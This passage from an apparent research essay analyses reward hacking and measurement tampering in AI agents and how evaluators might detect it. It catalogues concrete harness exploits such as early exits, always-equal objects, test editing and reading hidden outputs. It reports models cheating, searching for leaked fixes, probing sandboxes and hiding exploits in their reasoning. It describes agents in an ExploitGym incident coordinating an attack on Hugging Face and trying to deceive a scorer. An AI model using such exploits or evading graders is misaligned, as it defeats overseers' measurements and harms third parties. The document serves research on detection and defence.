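| The AI makes the camera play a loop | Yes, with the input | Yes |
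| The AI leaves the camera alone and puts a glass copy on the pedestal | It depends on the range that the developers intended | Yes |
| A thief leaves a glass copy, and the AI predicts this but had no part in it | No | Yes |

Everitt and colleagues support the first entry by explaining why a reward function that takes the whole history as input can't generally prevent its own replacement. Once a new function is in place, the old one can no longer penalize the agent. Developers can protect the program or change how the agent plans, but giving the evaluator better concepts would not help.

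The glass copy is harder to classify. The camera works normally and shows whatever is in front of it. But Everitt and colleagues count holding a picture in front of a camera as tampering, because they define the input by its relation to the features that matter, not to the whole scene. By that standard, using the copy counts as tampering too, unless the developers expected the evaluator to deal with copies.

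The thief's copy avoids this difficulty because the AI has done nothing, and tampering requires the agent to influence the reward process. The predictor can represent the theft while the evaluator gives the video the highest score. Reward tampering and representational gaps therefore overlap, but neither category contains the other.

The repair agent shows why developers need to know which problem they face. Suppose it can edit the harness or write a program that exits early with a success status. If it scored its plans with a saved copy of the original harness, editing the harness would gain it nothing, but the early exit would work as well as before because the original harness counts it as a pass.

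## Whether trained models represent the mechanism or repeat a learned shortcut

The repair agent's early exit counts as a pass whether or not the agent knows why. On the deflationary view, a current policy that exploits a test harness is mostly repeating what earned reward before. If so, the policy has no model of the harness, so the exploit doesn't come from a mismatch between two models of the world.

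### How training strengthens an exploit that nobody modelled

Much of the theory comes from Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner writes that in many set-ups reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and he objects to treating it as a statement of what is good that the trained agent then pursues. For example, a reward for picking up trash strengthens the internal routines that led the agent to recognise the trash, seek it and put it away. He concludes that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

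The arithmetic of training shows how little understanding an exploit needs. Suppose the repair agent has two options for each bug: honest repair, which earns 0.608 on average, and a forged pass, which earns 0.95. Let p be the probability that it forges, and let z = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds. The average reward is 0.608 + 0.342p. Policy-gradient training adjusts a policy in the direction that raises its average reward, so in this simplified case it increases z at a rate proportional to

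0.342 × p(1 − p).

The formula contains a reward difference and a probability, but no term for what the agent knows. It also shows why early exposure matters. If p starts at zero, it stays there. An agent that starts by forging on one in a million bugs needs about 9,000 times as much training to reach 50% as an agent that starts at 1%.

A small amount of bad training data can provide that start. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a test environment where a model can either solve a math problem or manipulate the harness that checks the answer, so researchers can measure true and reported success separately. In its experiments, open-weight models could learn the manipulation from fine-tuning on example solutions, even when only 1% of the examples contained it.

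Removing every bad outcome from the training data may not prevent reward hacking either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues found that training on perfectly labelled outcomes could still increase it, even on problems from the same distribution. They generated answers under one prompt and trained the model on them under another. The result fits Turner's view that training strengthens the process that led to an answer as well as the answer itself.

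But reinforcement learning can also strengthen a policy's model of the grader, even though it doesn't require one. Suppose ten environments each have a different weakness. A memorised exploit passes in one of them, whereas a policy that works out how each grader can fail passes in all ten. If both strategies turn up during training, the second gets more reward, so training strengthens it faster.

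Turner's claim about what a policy values doesn't contradict the mismatch view, which depends on what the policy represents. A policy might never pursue reward for its own sake and still model its grader in detail.

### Searching for answers that were not there

*Coding or Cheating?* applies the deflationary view to current coding models. The study gave nine models three attempts at each of 20 repair tasks from three large projects: Linux, the video toolkit FFmpeg and the compiler toolkit LLVM. The tasks were hard enough that repeated attempts earned inconsistent scores. The models could read files but not change them, and they had no network access. The experimenter had removed all later versions of the code from the repository, so the models could not look up the official fix.

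Most of them looked for one anyway. The study divides their attempts into three levels of severity. At the lowest, an agent looks for later versions of the code through ordinary version control. At the next, it searches the version-control system's internal storage. At the highest, it searches the rest of the machine or probes the limits of its sandbox. The study counts both routine browsing of the project's history and recalling a fix from memory as honest work.

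These counts come from the study's matrix of attempts, since it does not report percentages. On the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, two MiniMax models made attempts on nine tasks each, and five other models made attempts on between four and six. Kimi K2.7 Code and Claude Opus 4.8 made none, apart from looking up installed packages to fix a build problem, which the study regards as ordinary engineering. Opus 4.8 made no attempts on the ten Linux tasks either. The study did not include OpenAI's models. Only two of the 20 tasks drew no attempts from any model, and both were easy. One required correcting a malformed email address, and the other required adding a missing label for an image format.

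*Coding or Cheating?* interprets the searches as a shortcut the models learned in training environments that leaked answers. This fits the findings that the searches continued although there was nothing to find, that they usually began after honest work had stalled, and that different models used similar sequences of commands. But the study did not test this explanation, since it did not compare models trained in leaky environments with models that weren't. The searches may also be similar just because there are few places where a fix could be.

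One of its own cases also complicates the explanation. While working on a fault in Linux's networking code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that people who build benchmarks often copy a repository as it stood before the fix. It guessed that the fix might still be somewhere in the copy and searched the places where it would be. In another case, GLM 5.3 Flash recalled that a fix existed, tried to download it, checked whether the connection had really failed, and eventually worked out the fix from the code. Both agents acted on an idea of how their environment was made, though they may have learned that idea together with the habit of looking for an existing fix.

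These agents were looking for an answer, not trying to make a grader misreport. Like the copied Django fix, the resulting program might have worked. The study is therefore better evidence of how models represent their environments than of how they represent graders.

### Four signs of a model

Developers need observations that would count against the view that a policy only repeats a learned shortcut. The table lists four signs that a policy represents the mechanism it exploits, and how a shortcut could produce something similar.

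| Sign | What would count | How a shortcut could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit changes with the mechanism | The policy switches exploits when it learns of a change, before any new reward | Its training covered both versions |
| Its reasoning refers to the grader | A belief about the grader explains a choice that would otherwise make no sense | It repeats phrases that went with rewarded behaviour |
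| Its internal activity tracks the mechanism | Altering that activity changes whether the policy uses the exploit | The activity tracks a cue, such as the word "test" |
| It exploits an unfamiliar grader | It finds a weakness that no training environment had | The new grader shares a weakness with an old one |

Suppose the developers change the repair agent's harness so that an early exit counts as a failure, and document the change. An agent that models the harness can read the documentation and switch to another exploit, or to honest repair, on the next bug, while an agent with only a habit keeps exiting early until training weakens it.

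Many real cases may combine a learned shortcut with a model of the mechanism. Training might teach a policy the general habit of looking for a workaround when it gets stuck. The policy could then use its broad knowledge of software to model the mechanism and find an exploit. That is enough to support the mismatch view, which doesn't depend on how the policy acquired the habit.

### Exploits that fit the tests

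In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) rewrote the tests of two coding benchmarks to contradict the written tasks. They told models to follow the written task, so any pass meant the model had violated that instruction. One version contained a single wrong value, such as a test requiring 3 when the correct answer was 2. The other contained contradictory tests, such as one requiring 2 and another requiring 3 for the same input.

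Each version had 349 tasks from SWE-bench, where a model works on a whole software project, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, where it writes a single function. GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value, but only 2.9% of such tasks from LiveCodeBench. It passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests.

The two versions call for different exploits. In the first, one expected value is wrong, so a program can pass by recognising that test and returning the wrong answer, which is called special-casing. In the second, the tests contradict each other, and special-casing isn't enough because no ordinary value equals both 2 and 3. OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing in the first version. In the second, GPT-5 and o3 used four kinds of exploit, each in more than 14% of their cheating runs: special-casing, editing the tests, giving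 different results on successive calls, and returning objects that count as equal to anything.

This is good evidence of adaptation, because models with a fixed habit of special-casing by input would have failed the contradictory tests. It doesn't show that the models predicted which exploit would work. They could submit up to ten times and received feedback on failed tests, so they may have found some exploits by trial and error.

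Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated in less varied ways, and more than 79% of their exploits involved editing the tests. When Zhong and colleagues reversed such edits before scoring, cheating fell particularly sharply for Claude Opus 4.1. A model that chose whatever would pass should have switched to other exploits. Claude Opus 4.1's failure to switch looks more like a habit, although a model willing to edit tests but not to write deceptive code would behave the same way.

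Instructions also strongly affected how often the models cheated. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and report flawed tests. For o3, the rate fell from more than 85% to 33%. On contradictory SWE-bench tasks, an option to hand the problem to a human reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

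These drops support Turner, because a policy that valued passing tests above everything else would not give it up so easily. They are weak evidence about whether the models represent the tests, because a model that does represent them could also stop exploiting them when asked.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that were easy in their original form, whereas *Coding or Cheating?* found more on hard tasks. This is probably because the studies count different things. *Coding or Cheating?* counts attempts to cheat, which are rare when a model can solve the task honestly. *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful exploits, and none of its tasks has an honest solution. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need more time to understand a difficult project, even just to cheat. If they are right, these exploits depend on understanding the program rather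 than on a fixed routine that works anywhere.

Another of their results better fits the view that models repeat a learned shortcut. On SWE-bench, models cheated more when they had a fuller set of tools. Zhong and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the models mostly with such tools, so the familiar setting brought out behaviour learned in training.

The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025, and the problem has not gone away. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those runs:

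| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. After METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data for several informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every usable run on those tasks. METR did not publish a cheating rate. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, but METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

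In one kind of exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A submission that only reveals the tests doesn't complete the task, so it is useful only for what the agent learns from it. This suggests the policy represents the hidden tests as something it can learn about. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a reward at the end of a run reinforces all the steps that led to it, so training could turn "probe, then exploit" into a routine.

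### What the models' reasoning shows

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. An incident the following month produced far more reasoning of this kind. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks where an agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

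*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer's code, information about it or direct access to it. About 60% of the sample mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. These figures come from an AI analysis using GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators did not have time to check in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was also responsible for about 5% of the activity in the incident, and an unreleased OpenAI research model was responsible for the rest.

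The agents' mistake about the scorer is more informative than the figures. Within hours, they had worked out how to derive the flag for any task without solving it, and submitting that flag would have earned a perfect score. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. They spent days trying to deceive such a scorer, but according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI did not use one.

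A policy that only repeated what the actual scorer rewarded would have submitted the flag. The agents' behaviour makes sense only given what they believed about the scorer, which they had taken from a document. Because that belief was wrong, it is the clearest sign in the incident that they had a model of the scorer. The shortcut view could still be right if earlier training included scorers that did read transcripts, and this made the agents cautious in general. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it can't rule this out.

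Some agents also weighed their options explicitly. One considered interfering with the scoring process, estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases but carried a risk of perhaps more than 20%, and abandoned the plan. Its estimates depended on details of its situation, such as how confident it was in the flag it had derived, whereas a learned habit might produce only cautious phrases.

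The agents' model of the scorer was incomplete, though. They looked for ways to disguise their recorded actions but did not seem to do the same for their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. Many had no clear account of how attacking Hugging Face would help them and explored in case they found something interesting. This opportunistic exploration resembles the behaviour in *Coding or Cheating?*, and a general habit of searching when stuck explains it well.

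Written reasoning can also leave out what a model has learned. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters on difficult programming problems. The models earned reward for passing a test harness with three known weaknesses: a program could exit early with a success status, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that changed how the harness reported failures. A second evaluator without those weaknesses ran the same solutions, but its results did not affect the reward.

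In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the weaknesses. Passes on the weak harness rose during training, while passes on the strict one stayed near zero. Prohibiting the exploits in the instructions delayed and reduced them but did not prevent them. In the other version, the models first read synthetic documents about the testing environment, and the instructions during reinforcement learning did not mention reward hacking. Exploits still appeared in all four models.

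In the second version, the reasoning that accompanied confirmed exploits hid them or presented them as legitimate in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. When Hu and colleagues separately questioned a Qwen model from the first version, it could still identify the mechanisms as reward hacks, but it described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking. A lack of openly stated plans is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand what it is doing.

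The experiment follows an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). According to Hu and colleagues, that study showed that reinforcement learning on coding tasks can bring out exploits based on information a model already has about its testing environment. This weakens one form of the deflationary view, in which a policy finds an exploit by chance and learns only that it works, because in these cases the model already had the information and reward led it to use it.

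But reward also seems to have determined which exploit each model used. In the version with documents, Llama and Gemma mostly exited early, while the larger Qwen model mostly changed how the harness reported failures. Every working exploit earned the same pass, so a policy choosing by expected score had no reason to prefer one. Going by the earlier arithmetic, preferences could form anyway because training most quickly strengthens the exploits a model already uses fairly often.

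Even when a model's reasoning mentions the tests, its meaning can be unclear. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using outdated option names, but a rewritten test required the old name to take priority. The model did what the test required and called this backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

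### What internal activity could settle

*ImpossibleBench*, *Coding or Cheating?* and the two METR investigations examined models' behaviour and written reasoning but not their internal activity, so they leave open whether a policy internally tracks the mechanism. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, it would do so only if a simple function mapped its activity onto a simplified state of the harness.

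For the repair agent, researchers could prepare pairs of situations that differ only in one line of the documentation, which says whether an early exit counts as a pass. They could train a simple classifier to recover this fact from the agent's activity, then test it on documentation with different wording. If the classifier still worked, the activity would probably track the fact rather than the wording.

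Researchers would also have to show that the agent uses the information, since a network may represent many things that do not affect its next action. Suppose they changed the network's internal activity so that it represented "an early exit fails" instead of "an early exit passes". If the agent then stopped exiting early, that would be strong evidence that its choice depends on a model of the harness. If it continued, it would be following a habit despite having the relevant knowledge. These two cases are hard to distinguish from behaviour alone, and the Qwen model that could name its own exploits might be an example of either.

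### Graders that the models had not met

A memorised exploit should fail when the grader is new, but few experiments use a new grader that can distinguish a learned shortcut from a representation of the mechanism. Zhong and colleagues cite *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues trained language models in simple environments that were easy to game. The models then hacked more complex environments, and sometimes modified their own reward function and training code. They did more than repeat a single exploit, but a general habit of changing whatever determines the score, combined with ordinary programming skill, could explain their behaviour.

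To study how exploits spread from one model to another, Hu and colleagues gave other models ten passing solutions from a trained agent, all to different problems, and asked them to write their own code for a new problem. The table shows how often four of these models produced a confirmed exploit.

| Model that received the examples | Examples mostly changed how the harness reports failures | Examples mostly exited early |
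|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The examples came from agents that had both read the documents and gone through reinforcement learning. Agents with only one of the two passed on almost no exploits.

The grader had the same weaknesses as in the examples, so a model could succeed by imitation. The difference between the columns also suggests imitation, because both exploits produce a pass and a model that chose by predicted score should have been about as willing to copy either. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration files looked like reusable test infrastructure, while an early exit looked unrelated to the problem. Models may have copied whatever resembled normal code. Or they may have understood both exploits and refused the more blatant one, in which case they understood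 the harness better than their behaviour indicates.

The tasks in *Coding or Cheating?* came from a private collection that shares no problems with the public benchmarks, so the models could not have learned the test cases from those benchmarks. But a software repository with hidden tests is a very familiar kind of environment, and searching it for a leaked answer would have worked in many others like it.

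The Hugging Face incident comes closer to a test with an unfamiliar grader. The agents did not have the scorer's code and ran experiments to learn about the scorer. Some ended their own runs early, with no benefit to themselves, so that others could see what happened when the scorer started. A habit learned only from an agent's own rewards would not obviously lead it to do this. But one OpenAI researcher said that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases, and OpenAI has described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Training may therefore have rewarded parts of this behaviour.

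The agents also never showed that they understood the scorer well enough to exploit it. Early on 12 July, many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running, probably because something outside the experiment ended their runs before they could submit. They had learned the beginning of the scorer's start command, and as far as the investigators could tell, they still believed that the scorer would read their transcripts.

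## Whether evaluators can be made to notice tampering

OpenAI had no scorer of the kind the agents in the Hugging Face incident expected, but developers can try to build evaluators that notice tampering. What those evaluators need in order to work bears on the dispute between the four views. If more sensors or a better-guarded harness are enough, the evaluator mainly lacked information. If the evaluator has to read the policy's internal activity, the policy had something the evaluator lacked. If an evaluator can read that activity and still can't find the fact it needs, the mismatch between their models goes beyond access to information. On the shortcut view, the search may also fail because the policy never represented the mechanism.

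### Four datasets with known fakes

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues ran the first direct test in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They define measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements at once so that an outcome seems to have occurred when it hasn't. Each example in their datasets consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a label for whether the outcome actually occurred. Every measurement is positive in both "real positives" and "fake positives", but the outcome occurred only in the real ones.

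The examples are split into a trusted set, where the measurements always agree with the truth, and an untrusted set, where they sometimes don't and the detector has no labels showing when. This imitates a system that first learns from human demonstrations, which people understand, and then goes through reinforcement learning, after which people may no longer understand what it does.

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Trusted examples |
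|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is a "Diamond" object still in the vault after a short Python program has run? | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed contents include "Diamond" | Programs built from 29 simple templates that never fool the measurements |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in a story really reach its profit target? | What an auditor would conclude from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Simply written stories with less variety |
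| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition in a list of editing rules? | Whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Lists without edits that imitate those of the last rule |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | The results of 5 to 10 tests | Functions of at most four lines |

In one fake positive from the vault, some code replaces the functions that report shine and printed contents, and then the robber's code swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock. In a fake positive from the last dataset, a function that should add two numbers returns twice the first one, and it passes because the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Nobody has interfered with those tests, so Everitt and colleagues would not count this as tampering, but the evaluator has the same problem of telling a good result from one that only looks good.

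### Detectors built on a model that predicts the measurements

For each dataset, Roger and colleagues started with a pretrained language model of between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. Most of their detectors use a version they had trained to predict the measurements from the text, much as the SmartVault's predictor forecasts footage. Training on the trusted set alone can't distinguish a detector that reports the truth from one that reports the measurements, because the two agree there. The same ambiguity exists between the direct translator and the human simulator.

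They compared seven ways of breaking the tie. Several use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity while the network stays fixed.

- Fine-tuning on the trusted set trains the whole model there and relies on the truth being easier to learn than the measurements.
- Fine-tuning on both sets trains the model to predict the measurements, in the hope that it will be less confident about tampered examples.
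- A trusted-set probe reads the measurement predictor's activity and learns from trusted examples only.
- Probing for evidence of tampering teaches a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that an attempt at tampering partly failed, and successful attempts may look similar inside the model.
- Dirtiness probing teaches a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, real and fake together. It works if the fakes look stranger than the real ones.
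- Probing after concept erasure first removes the direction in the activity that shows whether all the measurements are positive. A probe then learns from the trusted set, where it has to rely on something else.
- Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model to predict each measurement separately on all examples. It trains the prediction that they are all positive on everything except the untrusted examples where they are, so the model has less chance to connect signs of tampering with that prediction.

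A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. This is a form of AUROC, a standard measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To estimate an upper limit on this score, Roger and colleagues trained the same models on the true answers, which the detectors have no access to.

On the vault, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues write in one place that four techniques come close to the ceiling on this dataset and in another that none does. On the stories, a probe trained on the true answers was nearly perfect. Probing for evidence of tampering was the best detector but fell far short of that, and some simpler methods tended to score the fakes higher than the real cases. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering beat the simple baselines but did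 not approach the ceiling. On function correctness, the dataset closest to a problem that developers are likely to face soon, no technique beat the simplest baselines.

The stories are the most informative case for the dispute between the views. The near-perfect probe shows that the predictor's activity contains the answer in a form that a simple classifier can read. The detectors fail because they have no way to identify which part of the activity is the answer. This is a mild failure of translation, since anyone can understand whether the money is in the account, and true labels would solve the problem.

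### How far a score of 0.93 goes

If the scores of real and fake positives follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 rejects about a third of the real positives when its threshold lets through 5% of the fakes. Roger and colleagues showed that developers could set such a threshold without labels by fitting two bell curves to the detector's scores. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and their two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

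The imagined filter would be useful for cleaning a training set. One in five positives in the vault's untrusted training data is fake, and the filter would cut this to fewer than one in fifty. It is harder to guard against a policy that searches for plans the detector accepts. If each forged plan has an independent 5% chance of getting through, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 different plans will. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their datasets and did not train any policy to evade detection, so their scores don't measure this risk.

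The vault detectors did about as well on kinds of action left out of training, which suggests that they don't only recognise tricks from their training data. But replacing Python's keywords with arbitrary letters hardly changed the scores, so the models may have been picking up patterns in the data instead of using what they had learned about programs. A simpler version of exclusion fine-tuning, without the part that was supposed to matter, scored 0.90, which counts against the theory behind the method.

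The vault's test set also leaves out cases where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. A tampering detector should flag these cases and a diamond detector should accept them, so a high score on a test set without them doesn't show which kind the developers have built. Roger and colleagues accept this because either kind could remove the incentive to tamper. They also think tampering should be easier to detect than other things an AI knows, because failed attempts leave evidence and successful tampering has to reproduce the normal agreement between measurements by abnormal means. The datasets for text properties and function correctness contain no strong evidence of failed attempts, which may be why the detectors did worse on them.

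### Keeping both interpretations

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, tried to learn both interpretations of the trusted data instead of hoping that training would select the right one. Their method trains several classifiers, usually two, that all fit the labelled examples. It then trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on the unlabelled examples where they already disagree most. One classifier might learn to track the diamond and another the measurements.

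Daniels and colleagues report competitive results on the measurement tampering benchmark without using any measurements from the untrusted set, whereas probing for evidence of tampering needs those measurements to find the examples where they disagree. Daniels and colleagues still need a way to pick the right classifier, and they suggest using a few true labels from the new situations. Nobody has those labels for tampering that people can't recognise. Developers could instead treat any disagreement between the classifiers as a warning, which doesn't require picking one.

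The method also needs a lower limit on how often the interpretations disagree. In tests on image and language datasets, a limit of 10% gave the best results when the true rate was 10%. A limit of 50% did best at true rates of 50% or more and poorly below that. Developers who suspect tampering usually won't know how common it is, which makes the limit hard to choose.

A more direct approach is to show a detector examples of cheating. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity word by word as it writes. The researchers fine-tune one version of the model on reward hacking and another as a control, convert the activity of both into a smaller set of features, and train a classifier on these to estimate whether an answer is a hack. Such a monitor could act before the answer is finished.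 But its labels come from hacks that people have already collected, so it starts with information that the 2023 detectors lacked.

### Asking whether the picture looks good for the normal reason

An evaluator might not need examples of tampering if developers could explain why observations look good when nothing is wrong. This is the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers would start with cases where a diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. They would use the model's internals to explain why it predicts that picture. Whenever the model predicts the picture in a new case, they would test whether the same explanation holds.

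The normal explanation for the diamond's image might be that the camera picks up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable. If he plays a loop to the camera, the light no longer comes from the diamond. ARC argues that even a replica exact to the last atom wouldn't fit the normal explanation. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but here an enormous disturbance happened to leave the arrangement as it was.

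Let f(x) be how strongly the model predicts, for input x, that the diamond will look safe, and let E[f] be the average of f over the normal cases. For a new input x\*, ARC wants to know how much of f(x\*) − E[f] the normal reasons explain. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but this method looks for unusual processing, so it could accept a strange-looking input that the model handles normally and flag an ordinary-looking one that the model handles unusually.

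An evaluator of this kind would not need a concept of a loop or a hairdryer, so it could handle a missing variable without translating the policy's representation of the trick. But good outcomes can also have new causes. If a guard catches the robber and puts the diamond back, the diamond is on its pedestal because the guard returned it, not because it was left undisturbed, and the method would presumably flag the case. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, and somebody still has to check whether the diamond is there.

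The plan depends on a notion of "explanation" that ARC didn't have when it published the proposal. Even with one, developers would still have to find the explanation of a particular behaviour in a large network, which ARC called quite difficult and possibly infeasible. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* notes that no definition of an anomalous mechanism is generally accepted, and that finding a definition is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

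One of ARC's proposed tests uses the Game of Life, in which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Two sensors lie on its path, and in every training case the second detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first because the same glider has reached both. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. The readings are identical, so the detector has to use the model's activity to distinguish this case from the training cases. ARC expects ordinary training to solve this puzzle, but thinks a solution based on explanations would be likely to work in harder cases as well.

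### Detecting a change of method in quirky models

Researchers lack a definition of "explanation", so they have tested simpler detectors, which learn what a model's activity looks like in normal cases and flag activity that is very different. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". A simple detector trained only on the Alice prompts separated the two kinds of prompt with an average AUROC of 0.95.

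That result was partly an artefact, because every normal prompt contained the same name and a detector could succeed by detecting its absence. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) gave each character 16 names instead of one. They trained their detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on difficult questions with new names. For the detector they checked on Mistral 7B, this made the task as hard or harder on every dataset except modular addition.

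The table gives results for some of the tasks on which both models had learned the two kinds of behaviour. The averages are over many detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
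| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic with both models. On the city questions, they did very well with Mistral but no better than guessing with Llama. The columns of best results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because developers could pick the best detector only if they already knew which prompts were anomalous. In an update on this work, EleutherAI called the weak results on Llama discouraging. Llama's average activity differed less between the two characters, which explained much of the gap between the models. Llama is the more capable model, but two models are too few to show that capability makes detection harder.

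More elaborate detectors didn't solve the problem. One used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a model's activity with a small number of active features, and its scores correlated at 0.99 with the simple detector's. Others estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer, which is closer to ARC's idea of a reason. These did worse overall but sometimes did slightly better than chance where the simple detectors failed completely.

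Johnston and colleagues also found that the detectors often did about as well on questions where the two characters would give the same answer as on questions where their answers would differ. A detector of mechanisms should behave like this, since the model may reach a right answer by the wrong method, but it also means that many correct answers would be flagged.

When detectors could also learn from unlabelled examples of the new situations, the best average for Mistral rose from about 0.85 to 0.94. Developers could use such a detector to reduce a recurring problem, but not to catch a disaster the first time it happens. Even the stronger results come from simple tasks in which the name "Bob" triggers a bad rule, and Bob never interferes with anyone's observations.

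### Hardening the graders of coding tasks

Developers of coding benchmarks mostly protect the grading process and do not interfere with what the model does. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, in each of which an agent completes 5 to 15 steps on the same codebase. A verifier grades each step in a separate container, an isolated environment that holds a copy of the agent's work. Because the verifier must run the agent's code, Zeng and colleagues treat that code as potentially hostile.

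The verifier ignores any compiled program the agent leaves behind and builds its own from the source code. It runs that program under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the reward file, and it stops the agent's processes before calculating the score. If the build fails or fewer tests run than required, the step gets no reward, so exiting early would not help the repair agent here.

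Hiding the expected outputs isn't enough when the official tests for a language or protocol are public, because a model may have memorised them. Zeng and colleagues therefore add modified versions. For a program that executes Ethereum transactions, for instance, they change the account balances and computation limits so the agent has never seen the right outputs. The tests for an interpreter for the Lua language include programs that should stop with an error, so an interpreter that ignores failed checks and runs everything to the end can't pass.

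During development, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own verifiers. The table gives some of the attacks that worked.

| Task | Attack | Result before the fix | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| File server | A background process writes a full reward into the reward file | The step passed | The score travels through a channel the agent can't write to |
| Java testing tool | A planted component reports every test as passed | The step passed | The verifier loads its own test runner first |
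| Go toolchain | A program reads the expected outputs from the disk | 62 of 133 cases passed | The graded code has no permission to read them |
| Protocol Buffers compiler | The official compiler, hidden in a compressed file, does the work | The step passed | The verifier searches every file the agent can write, including inside compressed ones |
| BoringSSL, a cryptography library | A cache returns stored answers to repeated inputs | 194 times faster, against 38 times for the reference solution | The inputs change on every timed call |

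These measurements show that verifiers built by people who were worried about cheating still had serious holes. The evidence that the finished verifiers are secure is weaker. Zeng and colleagues say they tested each new check against the attack that prompted it and against their reference solutions. They don't report how many attacks they tried or how often the nine models they evaluated cheated successfully. They acknowledge that a verifier may still miss some behaviour or wrongly reject it. The best model completed only 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks, so the models evidently had no easy exploit that worked everywhere, but a few passes could still be undeserved.

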